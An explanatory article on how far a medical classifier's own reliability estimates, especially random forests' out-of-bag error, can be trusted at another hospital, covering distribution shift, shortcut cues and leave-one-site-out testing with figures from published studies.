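# How far a medical classifier's own reliability estimates can be trusted at a new hospital

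## What can a classifier report about its own reliability, and what changes at another hospital?

A medical classifier is a program that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a table of laboratory values, and returns a label, such as "disease" or "no disease". Developers build a learned classifier by fitting its rule to data from past patients whose diagnoses they already have. Many learned classifiers also return an estimate of their own reliability, such as an error rate for the whole program or a probability for the individual patient. These estimates are based on the same past patients as the rule. Another hospital treats different patients, often with different machines, so an estimate that was right where the classifier was developed may be wrong there.

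Suppose developers train a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a partial or complete collapse of the lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. They train it on chest X-rays from hospital A (the source hospital), and hospital B (the target hospital) uses it. For each X-ray, the classifier computes a score between 0 and 1. It answers "pneumothorax" if the score is at or above a decision threshold and "no pneumothorax" if the score is below it.

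### Measuring the answers

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a product of this kind at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50. All 940 patients had also had a CT scan, and 21 had a pneumothorax that radiologists could confirm on the CT and see on the X-ray. The software flagged 19 of the 21, a sensitivity of 90%. It cleared 898 of the 919 patients without a visible pneumothorax, a specificity of 98%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, was also 98%, but that figure is almost worthless here because a program that always answered "no pneumothorax" would have got 919 patients right, two more than the software did. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, was only 48%, because 21 of the 40 alarms were false.

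Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold as well as the classifier. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* compared several thresholds for one pneumothorax detector. Among inpatients, sensitivity was 76% at the developer's threshold of 0.208 and 96% at 0.079. Among outpatients, lowering the threshold from 0.191 to 0.079 found no more cases and reduced specificity from 95% to 74%. The sample included few pneumothoraces, so the sensitivities are rough, but lowering any classifier's threshold can only add alarms, both true and false.

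The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Because it compares one diseased patient with one healthy patient, the share of diseased patients in the hospital does not affect it. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

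### What the classifier can output about itself

The coarsest self-assessment is a single error rate for the whole model. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, produces one as a by-product of training, called the out-of-bag error. This is the forest's error rate on the training patients when each patient is judged only by the trees that were not trained on that patient. An out-of-bag error of 3% describes hospital A's patients as a group and doesn't show which of them the forest gets wrong.

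A classifier can give more detail by reporting a probability for each case. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80 of every 100 patients whose X-rays are scored 0.8 for pneumothorax turn out to have one. Other methods give each X-ray an uncertainty score, such as how much several separately trained networks disagree about it. This score need not be a probability, because only the order matters when, for example, a radiologist re-reads the most uncertain 5% of the day's X-rays. Still other methods return a set of possible labels, which may contain "pneumothorax", "no pneumothorax" or both, and guarantee that the set contains the true label in, for example, 90% of cases. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the formal condition that past and new patients are interchangeable.

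"Reliable" can therefore mean that the whole model is accurate, that its probabilities are right on average, or that it can tell which single cases it gets wrong, and any of these can be true without the others. A classifier that is right about 90% of patients and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is fairly accurate, and its confidence is right on average, but the confidence can't help identify which 10% of its answers are wrong. Riley, Archer and colleagues give a real example in their guide for researchers, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024). They applied a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack to 38,642 patients whose data had not been used to develop it. The model ranked patients by risk fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number it predicted. But its predictions were too high for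 patients with a predicted risk above 0.2.

Some products don't show users the scores behind their answers. The software that Basar and colleagues tested gave them only yes-or-no answers and boxes drawn on the image, so they could not compute an AUC or any measure of calibration.

### Source error and target error

Write x for the input (the X-ray), y for the true label, f for the classifier and ℓ for a loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each hospital has a joint distribution of inputs and labels, P_A(x, y) and P_B(x, y). The two quantities of interest are the expected losses under these distributions:

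source error = E_A[ℓ(f(x), y)]

target error = E_B[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Any estimate the developers compute from hospital A's patients is an estimate of the source error, however carefully they hold patients back for testing. More patients from A make the estimate more precise but no closer to the target error. Hospital B cannot simply look up the target error, because patients who arrive after installation do not come with true labels, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

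The gap between the two errors is the sum, over all combinations of input and label, of [P_B(x, y) − P_A(x, y)] × ℓ(f(x), y). So the distributions do not have to be identical for the errors to agree. They have to agree in what bears on the loss. Hospital B may treat twice as many left-handed patients and the error stays put. For a yes-or-no classifier the condition takes a simple form. With π for the share of patients who have the disease,

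error = π × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

and if π, sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, the error is the same too.

But sensitivity is an average over patients, so it can change even when the software doesn't. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* measured a detector on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The detector found 97.4% of the large pneumothoraces (over 35 mm) and 44.9% of the smaller ones, or 61.0% overall. At a hospital where half of the pneumothoraces were large, the same two rates would give an overall sensitivity of about 71%.

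### Kinds of shift

Any difference between P_A(x, y) and P_B(x, y) is a distribution shift. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

and the usual names for shifts say which factor changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How often each kind of X-ray occurs, P(x) | The chance of disease given the X-ray | More elderly patients; an identical X-ray still means the same |
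| Prevalence | The share of patients with the disease, P(y) | The appearance of each class | Fewer collapsed lungs, which look as they did at A |
| Concept | The chance that a given X-ray carries the label | Possibly the X-rays themselves | Radiologists count a thin rim of air that A's radiologists ignored |
| Acquisition | How the same patient appears in the data | The patients and their anatomy | A portable machine with a blurrier image |

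Castro and colleagues call covariate shift "population shift" and concept shift "annotation shift", and they examine which shifts can be corrected. Under covariate shift, the rule learned at A remains valid at B. If the model is too simple to fit all patients equally well, the developers can retrain it with each patient weighted by P_B(x)/P_A(x). This helps only with kinds of patients that appear in A's data, and performance on other kinds isn't guaranteed. Concept shift can't be corrected this way. If the two hospitals mean different things by the label, somebody has to relabel cases. Castro and colleagues also describe manifestation shift, in which the disease itself takes a different form in the anatomy. They see no way to correct it without strong assumptions about how the form differs.

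Prevalence shift changes the chance of disease given the X-ray, but Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. Suppose 10% of hospital A's patients have a pneumothorax and 2% of hospital B's, and the classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.5, which is correct at A. The odds at A are 1 to 1. At B they are multiplied by (2/98) ÷ (10/90), about 0.18, so the correct probability is 16%. The same factor corrects the odds for every X-ray, provided that somebody knows B's prevalence and each class looks the same at both hospitals. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts (2023)* warns that without this correction, a rule that picks the class with the highest score can go wrong, and accuracy measured at one prevalence does not carry over to another. Prevalence also has a large effect on the share of alarms that are true. Pneumothorax was present in 6.8% of X-rays at one of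 the four hospitals of Basar and colleagues and in 0.3% at another. If the software had its overall sensitivity and specificity at both, about 74% of its alarms would be true at the first hospital and 11% at the second.

It is less settled what kind of shift a new scanner causes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis (2026)* lists scanners and protocols among the common causes of covariate shift. That label fits when the new machine only produces more of some kinds of image that A's machine also produced. But if the new machine blurs away the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung, an X-ray without that line is no longer good evidence of a healthy lung at B, as it was at A, so P(y | x) has changed. Castro and colleagues avoid the confusion by treating the patient's true anatomy as a separate variable that the image measures imperfectly.

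Real changes of site rarely fit a single case in the table. Chest drains, the tubes that let out the trapped air in a pneumothorax, are a good example. Most X-rays labelled pneumothorax in the dataset that *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging (2019)* examined contain a drain, so those patients are already being treated. A classifier can learn to detect the drain. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images (2022)*, one classifier reached an AUC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. The gap varies with the model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP (2026)* found AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. If hospital B uses the classifier in its emergency department, before anyone has placed a drain, the diseased class looks different, its share of the patients is probably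 different, and the X-ray machine may be different too.

A classifier can also learn differences in prevalence between hospitals during training. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* described a classifier trained on two hospital systems, one with far more pneumonia than the other. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from a third. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the joint test set. A network that can recognise the hospital from the image can therefore score well without being good at detecting pneumonia. Recognising the hospital is apparently easy. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to tell which of several public X-ray datasets an image came from, and it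 was almost always right.

The same two researchers trained seven kinds of network on each of four such datasets, tested every network on all four, and averaged the results over six labels, including pneumothorax. A network trained on Spanish X-rays had an AUC of 0.944 on its own dataset, 0.814 on images from the US National Institutes of Health, 0.646 on images from Stanford and 0.578 on images from a Boston hospital. When thresholds were kept as set on the source dataset, the networks in most transfers kept a very high sensitivity but lost most of their specificity, so they flagged nearly everyone.

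Differences in labelling may explain part of the drop in performance at another hospital. Software extracted most of these labels from written reports, and the datasets did not all use the same software. *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis? (2019)* named this as a possible cause when a network trained on one dataset lost between 0.04 and 0.12 of AUC on the other three. It cannot be the whole cause, because Stanford and Boston use the same labelling program, and Rafferty and Rajan's Boston networks still scored between 0.50 and 0.58 at Stanford, hardly better than chance. Most losses are probably smaller than this, since their study trained each network only once, on a reduced selection of images.

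### How large the loss is in practice

Riley and colleagues define external validation as applying a model, exactly as its developers specified it, to relevant data not used to develop it, and measuring how well its predictions fit. Reviewers have counted these studies in intensive care, where the models use patient records rather than images.

*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 studies of models that predict sudden kidney failure in intensive care. Only 14 included an external validation. Where a study gave both internal and external AUCs, the external one was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower. One model's AUC fell from 0.880 to 0.780, and another's from 0.787 to 0.656. A few models had higher external AUCs, including one that rose from 0.81 to 0.95.

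*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) is a larger review that covers deterioration of any kind, including death and sepsis. Of its 572 studies, 84 (14.7%) included external validation at a geographically separate hospital. For the other 488, readers have little more than the source error. Among the validated models, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model with an AUC of 0.85 at home would then rank about 19 of every 100 diseased-and-healthy pairs wrongly instead of 15. This average loss is smaller than the range that Shi and colleagues give, partly because it includes models that improved and partly because the statistical method gives extreme results little weight. The spread matters more to a hospital choosing one model. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, the worst lost 0.391,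 and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. Rockenschaub and colleagues attribute the gains to different patients rather than better prediction, because AUC rises when the sick and the well are easier to tell apart.

The 0.037 figure may understate how much performance drops at a new hospital. Researchers who plan an external validation may build more robust models. Nearly 80% of the validated studies used versions of a single public database from one Boston hospital, so the evidence covers few real changes of site. AUC can also stay high when a model does badly on other measures. In a 2019 sepsis prediction competition, which the review cites, the entries' AUC fell only slightly at a new hospital, but on a score that rewarded timely warnings, they did worse there than making no predictions at all.

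## How is out-of-bag error computed, and how accurate is it when the patients stay the same?

Out-of-bag error estimates the source error, so it should be tested on new patients from the same population as the training data. It is usually close to the true error on such patients, but it tends to be too high in small datasets with many predictors, and too low when the developers have used the left-out patients' diagnoses elsewhere in developing the classifier.

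### Trees, bootstrap samples and forests

A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions about their data. In a tree for ovarian tumours, the first question might be whether the blood marker CA125 is above a certain level, and the next whether the patient is older than 50. The patient follows the branch for each answer until she reaches a leaf, where the questions stop. The tree predicts the most common diagnosis among the training patients in that leaf.

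To grow a tree, the software starts with all its training patients and splits them into two groups using the question that best separates the diagnoses. A common measure of separation is the Gini index, the chance that two random patients from the same group have different diagnoses. The software then repeats the search within each group, and stops when a group is too small to split or contains only one diagnosis.

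A tree grown this far fits its training patients closely, and replacing a few of them can change many of its questions. A random forest reduces this instability by taking a vote among several hundred trees, which are made to differ in two random ways. First, each tree is trained on its own bootstrap sample. The software draws n times at random from the n training patients, putting each patient back after the draw, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Second, the software considers only a few randomly chosen predictors at each split, by default about the square root of the total number (10 out of 100, for example).

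### The calculation

A single draw misses a given patient with probability 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so the probability that all n of them miss her is

(1 − 1/n)^n → 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows.

The limit of about 0.368 is a good approximation even for small datasets, since the exact value is 0.349 for 10 patients and 0.366 for 100. In a forest of 500 trees, each patient is therefore out of bag for about 184 trees. The number varies by chance, usually between about 160 and 205.

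The out-of-bag error then takes four steps:

1. For patient i, find O(i), the set of trees whose bootstrap samples left her out.
2. Run her data through those trees only, and take their majority vote, ŷᵢ.
3. Compare the vote with her known diagnosis yᵢ. The loss ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) is 1 if the vote is wrong and 0 if it is right.
4. Do the same for all n patients and take the average:

OOB error = (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

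Suppose 184 of a forest's 500 trees were trained without a particular patient, whose tumour was benign. If 110 of those 184 trees classify it as malignant, she counts as one error, even if the full forest classifies it correctly. Thirty such errors among 1,000 patients give an out-of-bag error of 3%.

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, claimed in papers of 1996 and 2001 that the out-of-bag error removes the need for cross-validation or a separate test set, according to *Out of (the) bag* (Smith, Biggs and colleagues, 2024). A separate test set leaves fewer patients for training. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the patients into k groups and, for each group, train a forest on the other groups and test it on that one. This requires k forests, each grown from fewer patients. The out-of-bag error needs only one forest, and every patient contributes to it.

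There is also a good theoretical reason to expect the estimate to work. A bootstrap sample without patient i is a random sample from the other n − 1 patients, so the trees in O(i) form a forest grown without her. Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every group is a single patient, also tests each patient on a forest grown without her. Samyak, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests*, note that with enough trees the two estimates are almost equal.

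A hospital wants to know the error of the forest it is about to use, which may differ from the average error of forests that the same method would produce from other samples of patients. For logistic regression, cross-validation comes closer to the average error of such models than to the error of the particular model. For forests, Krupkin and Hardin (2023) found in *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests* that the out-of-bag error was closer to the error of the particular forest, on average over 1,000 simulated datasets per setting. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because the gaps they measured were all below one percentage point.

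### Why all the trees cannot judge the training patients

It would be simpler to run every training patient through the whole forest and count the mistakes. But about 316 of the 500 trees had the patient in their sample. If the trees grow until each leaf contains only one diagnosis, all 316 return the diagnosis that the developers supplied, and 316 votes are a majority. The forest would then make no mistakes on its training patients even if somebody had assigned the diagnoses by coin toss. (The exception is patients with identical data and different diagnoses, whom no tree can separate.)

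*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* measured the effect on three medical datasets. In each, a random 70% of the patients were used for training and the other 30% for testing, so the population stayed the same. The outcomes had more than two categories, and the measure was the polytomous discrimination index, a relative of the AUC. This index is the chance that a model, given one random patient from each category, correctly identifies the patient from a randomly chosen category. The table compares the forests with logistic regression on the same predictors.

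| Outcome | Chance level | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, training | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of ovarian tumour (5) | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Survival after brain injury (3) | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Type of stroke (4) | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The regression's training figures are a fair guide to its test figures, but the forest's are useless for this purpose. The forest is not necessarily a bad model, since it did better than the regression on the ovarian tumours, though worse on the other two. Plots of the ovarian forest's predictions showed sharp peaks of probability around individual training patients. Where many patients with the same tumour lay close together, the peaks merged into a real pattern. Isolated peaks did little harm on test data because few new patients fell on them.

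The same paper simulated 192 combinations of data and settings in which the best achievable AUC was set at 0.75 or 0.90. In most of them, the median AUC on the training cases was between 0.97 and 1. On new cases, the forests typically fell only 0.025 short of the best achievable AUC. A forest with a training AUC of 0.99 may therefore be good or mediocre, and a published figure for a forest means little unless researchers report which trees were used to score each case.

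### When the estimate is too high

Louppe (2014) remarks in *Understanding Random Forests* that random forests are supported more by practical success than by theory, and most of the evidence about out-of-bag error comes from simulations. For *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, Janitza and Hornung (2018) generated datasets of between 20 and 1,000 cases with 10, 100 or 1,000 numerical predictors. A few of the predictors were related to the class in some datasets, and none were in the others. They grew 1,000 trees on each dataset, compared the out-of-bag error with the error on 10,000 new cases from the same source, and repeated every setting 500 times.

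When two classes are equally common and the predictors carry no information, the true error is 50%. With 20 cases and 1,000 predictors, the out-of-bag error was 10 to 30 percentage points higher, so the forests appeared to do worse than chance. The gap was smaller with 100 cases and almost disappeared with 1,000 cases. It was also smaller when some predictors were informative, and 100 cases were then enough to remove it.

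Janitza and Hornung then used six sets of gene measurements from cancer patients, each with 2,000 to 7,129 predictors. They trained on only 20 or 30 patients at a time, with nearly equal classes, and kept others for testing. The out-of-bag error was about 5 percentage points too high. They chose these conditions because they expected a large bias, so 5 points is not typical of a hospital dataset with thousands of patients and a few dozen predictors.

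The cause is that leaving a patient out makes that patient's class slightly rarer in the training data. For example, a useless classifier might always predict the more common class in its training data. If there are 10 diseased and 10 healthy patients, leaving out a diseased patient leaves 9 diseased and 10 healthy, so the classifier predicts "healthy" and is wrong. When a healthy patient is left out, it predicts "diseased" and is also wrong. Leave-one-out cross-validation therefore gives this classifier an error of 100%, although it would be wrong for only about half of new patients.

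Trees behave like this classifier to some extent, because a tree that finds no useful predictor predicts the more common class in its sample. Janitza and Hornung drew 63.2% of the cases for each tree without replacement, or 12 out of 20. By my count, among the possible samples that leave out a given diseased patient, healthy patients outnumber diseased ones in 43% and diseased patients outnumber healthy ones in 22%; the rest are tied. So among the trees that vote on her, samples that favour the wrong class are about twice as common as samples that favour the right one. All the trees vote on a new patient, so the biases towards the two classes cancel out.

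The bias is smaller in larger datasets. With 1,000 patients, leaving one out still shifts the expected class balance by about 0.6 of a patient, but in a sample of 632 instead of 12. The bias grows when trees fall back on their sample's more common class more often, which happens when many predictors are irrelevant and, in balanced data, when each split considers only a few predictors. If one class is much larger in the whole dataset, nearly all the trees favour it, and leaving out one patient doesn't reverse that. Janitza and Hornung found hardly any bias when one class was five times as large as the other.

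Ordinary cross-validation had the same fault in their experiments, and they warn that an AUC computed from out-of-bag votes is too low for the same reason. Their remedy is stratified sampling, in which the software draws a fixed number of patients from each class for every tree, in proportion to the class sizes. In the example, every tree gets 6 diseased and 6 healthy patients, regardless of who is left out. This removed nearly all of the bias, though some remained when many predictors were informative, and growing the forest takes no extra computation.

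Overestimating the error is the safer mistake, because it may lead a developer to discard a useful forest but won't lead anyone to trust a bad one.

### When the estimate is too low

The out-of-bag calculation tests each patient only on trees trained without her diagnosis, but her diagnosis may still have influenced anything the developers did before the software drew the bootstrap samples.

Smith and colleagues studied one such step, the coding of categories as numbers. Suppose one predictor is the clinic that referred the patient. Some software ranks the clinics by the share of their patients who had a malignant tumour and uses the rank as the predictor. This is called target-based encoding because the code depends on the label to be predicted. If a clinic referred only one patient, its share is 0% or 100%, depending on her diagnosis. Trees grown without her can learn from the other patients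 that a high rank means malignant, and her clinic's rank then reveals her diagnosis.

To measure the leak, Smith and colleagues simulated individuals with one of three randomly assigned labels and a single categorical predictor unrelated to the label. The correct error estimate was therefore about 67%. The out-of-bag error was 67% when the categories were coded alphabetically, but lower with target-based codes, and it fell further with more categories or fewer individuals. A separate test set gave the correct estimate with either coding, except in the smallest datasets. The leak is easy to overlook because ranger, a widely used random forest program, can code the categories internally before it draws the bootstrap samples. Smith and colleagues recommend coding within each bootstrap sample or using a separate test set. Numerical predictors, such as laboratory values, do not have this problem.

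Choosing predictors using data from all the patients causes a similar leak. One of Janitza and Hornung's datasets has 7,129 gene measurements for 60 patients. If none of the genes were related to the outcome, testing each one at the 1% level would still select about 71 that differ between the groups by chance. A forest grown on those 71 would have a misleadingly low out-of-bag error, because the left-out patients' data had already been used to choose the genes. To avoid this, developers have to repeat the selection without the patients they test on.

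Tuning can cause a milder version of this problem. Developers often try several values for the number of predictors considered at each split and report the lowest out-of-bag error, which is partly low by chance. In a simulation with 20 cases and 1,000 predictors, Janitza and Hornung found that this made the stratified estimate much too low. With ordinary sampling, this downward bias nearly cancelled the upward bias, but developers can't rely on that happening. Growing a new forest with the chosen value and reporting its out-of-bag error removed most of the problem.

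Out-of-bag error can also mislead in medical imaging, because one patient often has several scans. If the software draws scans rather than patients, a tree can have one scan of a patient out of bag and another in its sample. With two scans per patient, this happens for about 63% of the trees used to test a given scan. With five, at least one of the other four is in the sample for 1 − 0.368⁴, or 98%, of those trees. The trees can then classify a scan correctly by matching it to others of the same patient, so the out-of-bag error reflects performance on new scans of patients already in the training data. Drawing whole patients, with all their scans, makes it an estimate for new patients again.

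### How precise the figure is

Even an unbiased error rate is uncertain when it is computed from a limited number of patients. If the mistakes on different patients were independent, an error rate e computed from n patients would have a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/n), and a 90% confidence interval would extend 1.645 standard errors to either side. For an out-of-bag error of 3%, the interval would be 2.1% to 3.9% with 1,000 patients and 0.2% to 5.8% with 100.

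The mistakes are not independent, however, because every patient is a test case for some trees and a training case for the others. Samyak and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 110 cases for each setting and checked how often the simple 90% interval contained the true error. It should have missed in 10% of datasets, but in the classification settings it missed in 17% to 28%. The size of the errors they report suggests that they scored the forest's vote shares by squared error instead of counting wrong answers, so the exact percentages may not apply to an error rate. The interval would probably still miss too often, since the same patients are reused either way.

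Samyak and colleagues propose two better intervals, neither of which requires growing new forests. The first, the jackknife-after-bootstrap, removes one patient at a time, recomputes the out-of-bag error from the trees that never used that patient, and derives the standard error from how much the result changes. In the same classification settings, this interval missed in at most 1.5% of datasets, so it was wider than necessary. The second estimates the effect of giving each patient slightly more weight, and its interval missed in between 1% and 15% of datasets. Both methods need more trees than the error estimate does, and Samyak and colleagues used 3,000.

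The bootstrap adds some noise because the number of different patients in the sample varies from tree to tree. With 1,000 patients, it is about 632, give or take around 10. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (Peng, 2025) tested whether this variation matters by drawing until each sample contained a fixed number of different cases. Peng compared this method with the ordinary bootstrap on standard datasets, using 100 random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random draws). Of 57 comparisons of average results, 6 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 3, and the significant differences went in both directions. Some differences seen with three seeds, the number in Breiman's original experiments, disappeared or reversed with 100. Peng used plain bagged trees, without the random choice of predictors at each split, but there is little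 reason to expect forests to be more sensitive.

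## Does a low out-of-bag error mean the classifier will work at another hospital?

A low out-of-bag error doesn't show that a forest will work at another hospital, because the patients left out of each tree come from the source hospital too. Suppose hospital A's forest has an out-of-bag error of 3%, and hospitals B and C want to use it. The forest could misclassify 4% of B's patients and 30% of C's, and its out-of-bag error would still be 3%. Although a high out-of-bag error is a reason to doubt the forest anywhere, a low one is evidence only about patients like A's, so someone still has to check whether the target hospital's patients are similar in the ways that affect the forest's accuracy.

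Sarica, Cerasa and Quattrone (2017) repeat Breiman's claim that the out-of-bag error removes the need for a separate test set in *Random Forest Algorithm for the Classification of Neuroimaging Data in Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of 12 studies. Two of those studies use out-of-bag accuracy as their measure of performance. One reached 82.3% in predicting which of 164 people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's disease. The claim is reasonable if the test set would have come from the same population as the training data, but a test set from another hospital measures how well the classifier works on a different population.

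### Cues that the left-out patients share

A forest can have a low out-of-bag error because it has learned patterns in hospital A's data that have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose A takes 500 chest X-rays at the bedside with a portable machine and 500 with a fixed machine. The bedside patients are sicker, so 80% of them have a pneumothorax, compared with 10% of the others. A forest that used only the machine type would label every portable X-ray "pneumothorax" and every fixed one "no pneumothorax". It would mislabel about 100 portable X-rays and 50 fixed ones, an error of 15%.

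The out-of-bag error would also be about 15%. The trees that vote on a patient were not trained on her X-ray, but they learned the link between machine and disease from other patients, and that link holds for her too. If hospital B uses portable machines for everyone and 20% of its patients have a pneumothorax, the forest flags every patient and misclassifies the 80% without one. Leaving patients out keeps memorisation of individual patients from lowering the error estimate, but it doesn't correct for a pattern that runs through all of A's data.

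Medical images contain information about the scanner that made them. Doran, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *“Real-world” radiomics from multi-vendor MRI*, collected breast MRI scans of 156 cancer patients from six types of scanner at one hospital. They described each tumour by numerical features of its shape, brightness and texture, an approach called radiomics. They then used the 92 patients with complete data to train several kinds of classifier, including random forests, to predict whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With image features alone, the mean AUC was 0.673. When they used the same methods to identify the scanner from the features, the AUC was much higher, between 0.91 and 1.

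These figures, which come from repeated cross-validation, show that a scanner cue was available, but not that the lymph node classifiers used it. The cue would help only if the cancer had spread more often in patients scanned on some scanners than on others. That can easily happen, for example if a hospital sends its more serious cases to its best scanner. Doran and colleagues treat the scanner information as a confounder, a factor that could produce a misleading link between image and disease. Out-of-bag testing could not have shown whether the classifiers used the cue, because the left-out patients were scanned on the same scanners.

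### Leaving out a whole site

Developers with data from several hospitals can run a harder test, called leave-one-site-out testing. They train the classifier on all the hospitals but one, measure its error on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. This gives them an error for each hospital as well as an average.

An ordinary out-of-bag test is easier than a test on a new hospital because it leaves out individual patients at random. If developers pool the patients of 17 hospitals, a tree trained without a particular patient has still trained on about 63% of the other patients from her hospital. It could therefore adapt to that hospital's scanner, its mix of patients and its doctors' way of labelling them. When the whole hospital is missing from the training data, the trees can't adapt to it in this way. Developers could build this harder test into the forest by drawing whole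 hospitals, with replacement, for each tree. With 17 hospitals, 17 draws miss a given hospital with probability (16/17)^17, or about 0.36, so roughly 178 of 500 trees could be tested on its patients.

Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets*, ran both kinds of test on the same data. Their classifier sorts brain scans by whether they are good enough to analyse, and was trained on the judgements of people who had looked at the scans. Like a random forest, it combines many decision trees, but it uses boosting, which trains each new tree with more weight on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. The researchers divided the 2,438 scans into 11 groups, which they treated as sites. Because people had accepted 93% of the scans, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity,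 on which guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy averaged 85.6% across sites when every site contributed training scans, and 78.2% when the site being tested was left out of training.

The seven-point gap is a rough figure. Three sites had no bad scans in the pooled test set, so they are missing from the first average but count towards the second. At two other sites, half of the pooled score depended on a single bad scan. The 78.2% may also be too high, because Bhalerao and colleagues ran these left-out tests with the features and settings that had worked best on the pooled data, which included scans from the site they were leaving out.

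The same data suggest that sites differ in more than their make of scanner. Four of the 11 groups came from Siemens machines with the same magnet strength, yet more than two thirds of the classifier's 80 features differed significantly in distribution between these groups. The other seven groups came from a single large Alzheimer's project, which used machines from three manufacturers. Fewer than 13% of the features differed among its main groups. Some of these groups were small, which makes differences harder to detect, but following a common protocol seems to have mattered more than using the same make of scanner.

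Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, give site-by-site results for an ordinary random forest. The forest classified people as having major depression or being healthy from how activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together on functional MRI. The main dataset contained 1,604 people from 17 sites in China, about half of them depressed. In ten-fold cross-validation, which mixed the sites, the forest classified about 67% of people correctly. Its average accuracy on sites left out of training was 59%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the forest lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

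The forest's accuracy ranged from 40% to 87% across the 17 sites and was below 50% at four of them. The standard deviation across sites was 11 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points at a site of average size (about 94 people), so most of the spread probably reflects real differences between sites, although chance causes more variation at small ones.

Leave-one-site-out testing also changed the ranking of the classifiers. Under cross-validation, the forest scored 67% and a simple penalised regression 62%. On left-out sites, the regression did slightly better, with 61% against the forest's 59%. A developer who chose the method with the best internal figure would have picked the forest, with no benefit at other sites.

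Even the harder test overestimated how well the forest would perform in another country. When Zheng and colleagues trained it on all the Chinese data and tested it at four sites in Japan, its accuracy ranged from 34% to 61% and was below 50% at three of them. At the worst site, it identified only 16% of the depressed patients. A forest trained and tested within the Japanese data reached 60%, so those scans did contain some usable information. Testing across the Chinese sites could measure how much performance varies among Chinese sites that share data with one another, but performance in Japan fell outside that range.

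Zheng and colleagues obtained all of these results after trying to remove site differences with ComBat, a method that estimates how much each site shifts and scales every measurement and then reverses the effect. They fitted it only to the training sites to keep the test fair, so the correction contained no estimate for the left-out site. It would also lack an estimate for a hospital that installed a finished product without adjusting it to its own scans.

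### How random forests have done elsewhere

Several forests have been tested on patients outside their development data. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and other complications of abdominal surgery. Only 15 of the studies tested their main model on later patients, at other centres or through independent investigators. *Predicting the risk of emergency admission with machine learning* (Rahimian, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 4.6 million patients at English general practices to predict who would have a first emergency admission to hospital within two years. It trained its models on patients from seven regions and tested them on patients from three others.

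| What the forest predicts | Internal AUC | AUC elsewhere | Patients in the second test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak after bowel surgery | 0.78 (internal) | 0.60 | External | Alghoul and colleagues |
| Complications after removal of the whole stomach | 0.897 (development) | 0.752 | External | Alghoul and colleagues |
| Complications after removal of the lower stomach | 0.885 (development) | 0.903 | External | Alghoul and colleagues |
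| Sepsis after a liver transplant | 0.731 (internal validation) | 0.755 | Later patients | Alghoul and colleagues |
| Emergency admission, basic predictors | 0.752 (5-fold cross-validation) | 0.736 | Other regions | Rahimian and colleagues |
| The same, with more predictors | 0.822 (5-fold cross-validation) | 0.799 | Other regions | Rahimian and colleagues |
| The same, with the timing of past events | 0.825 (5-fold cross-validation) | 0.810 | Other regions | Rahimian and colleagues |

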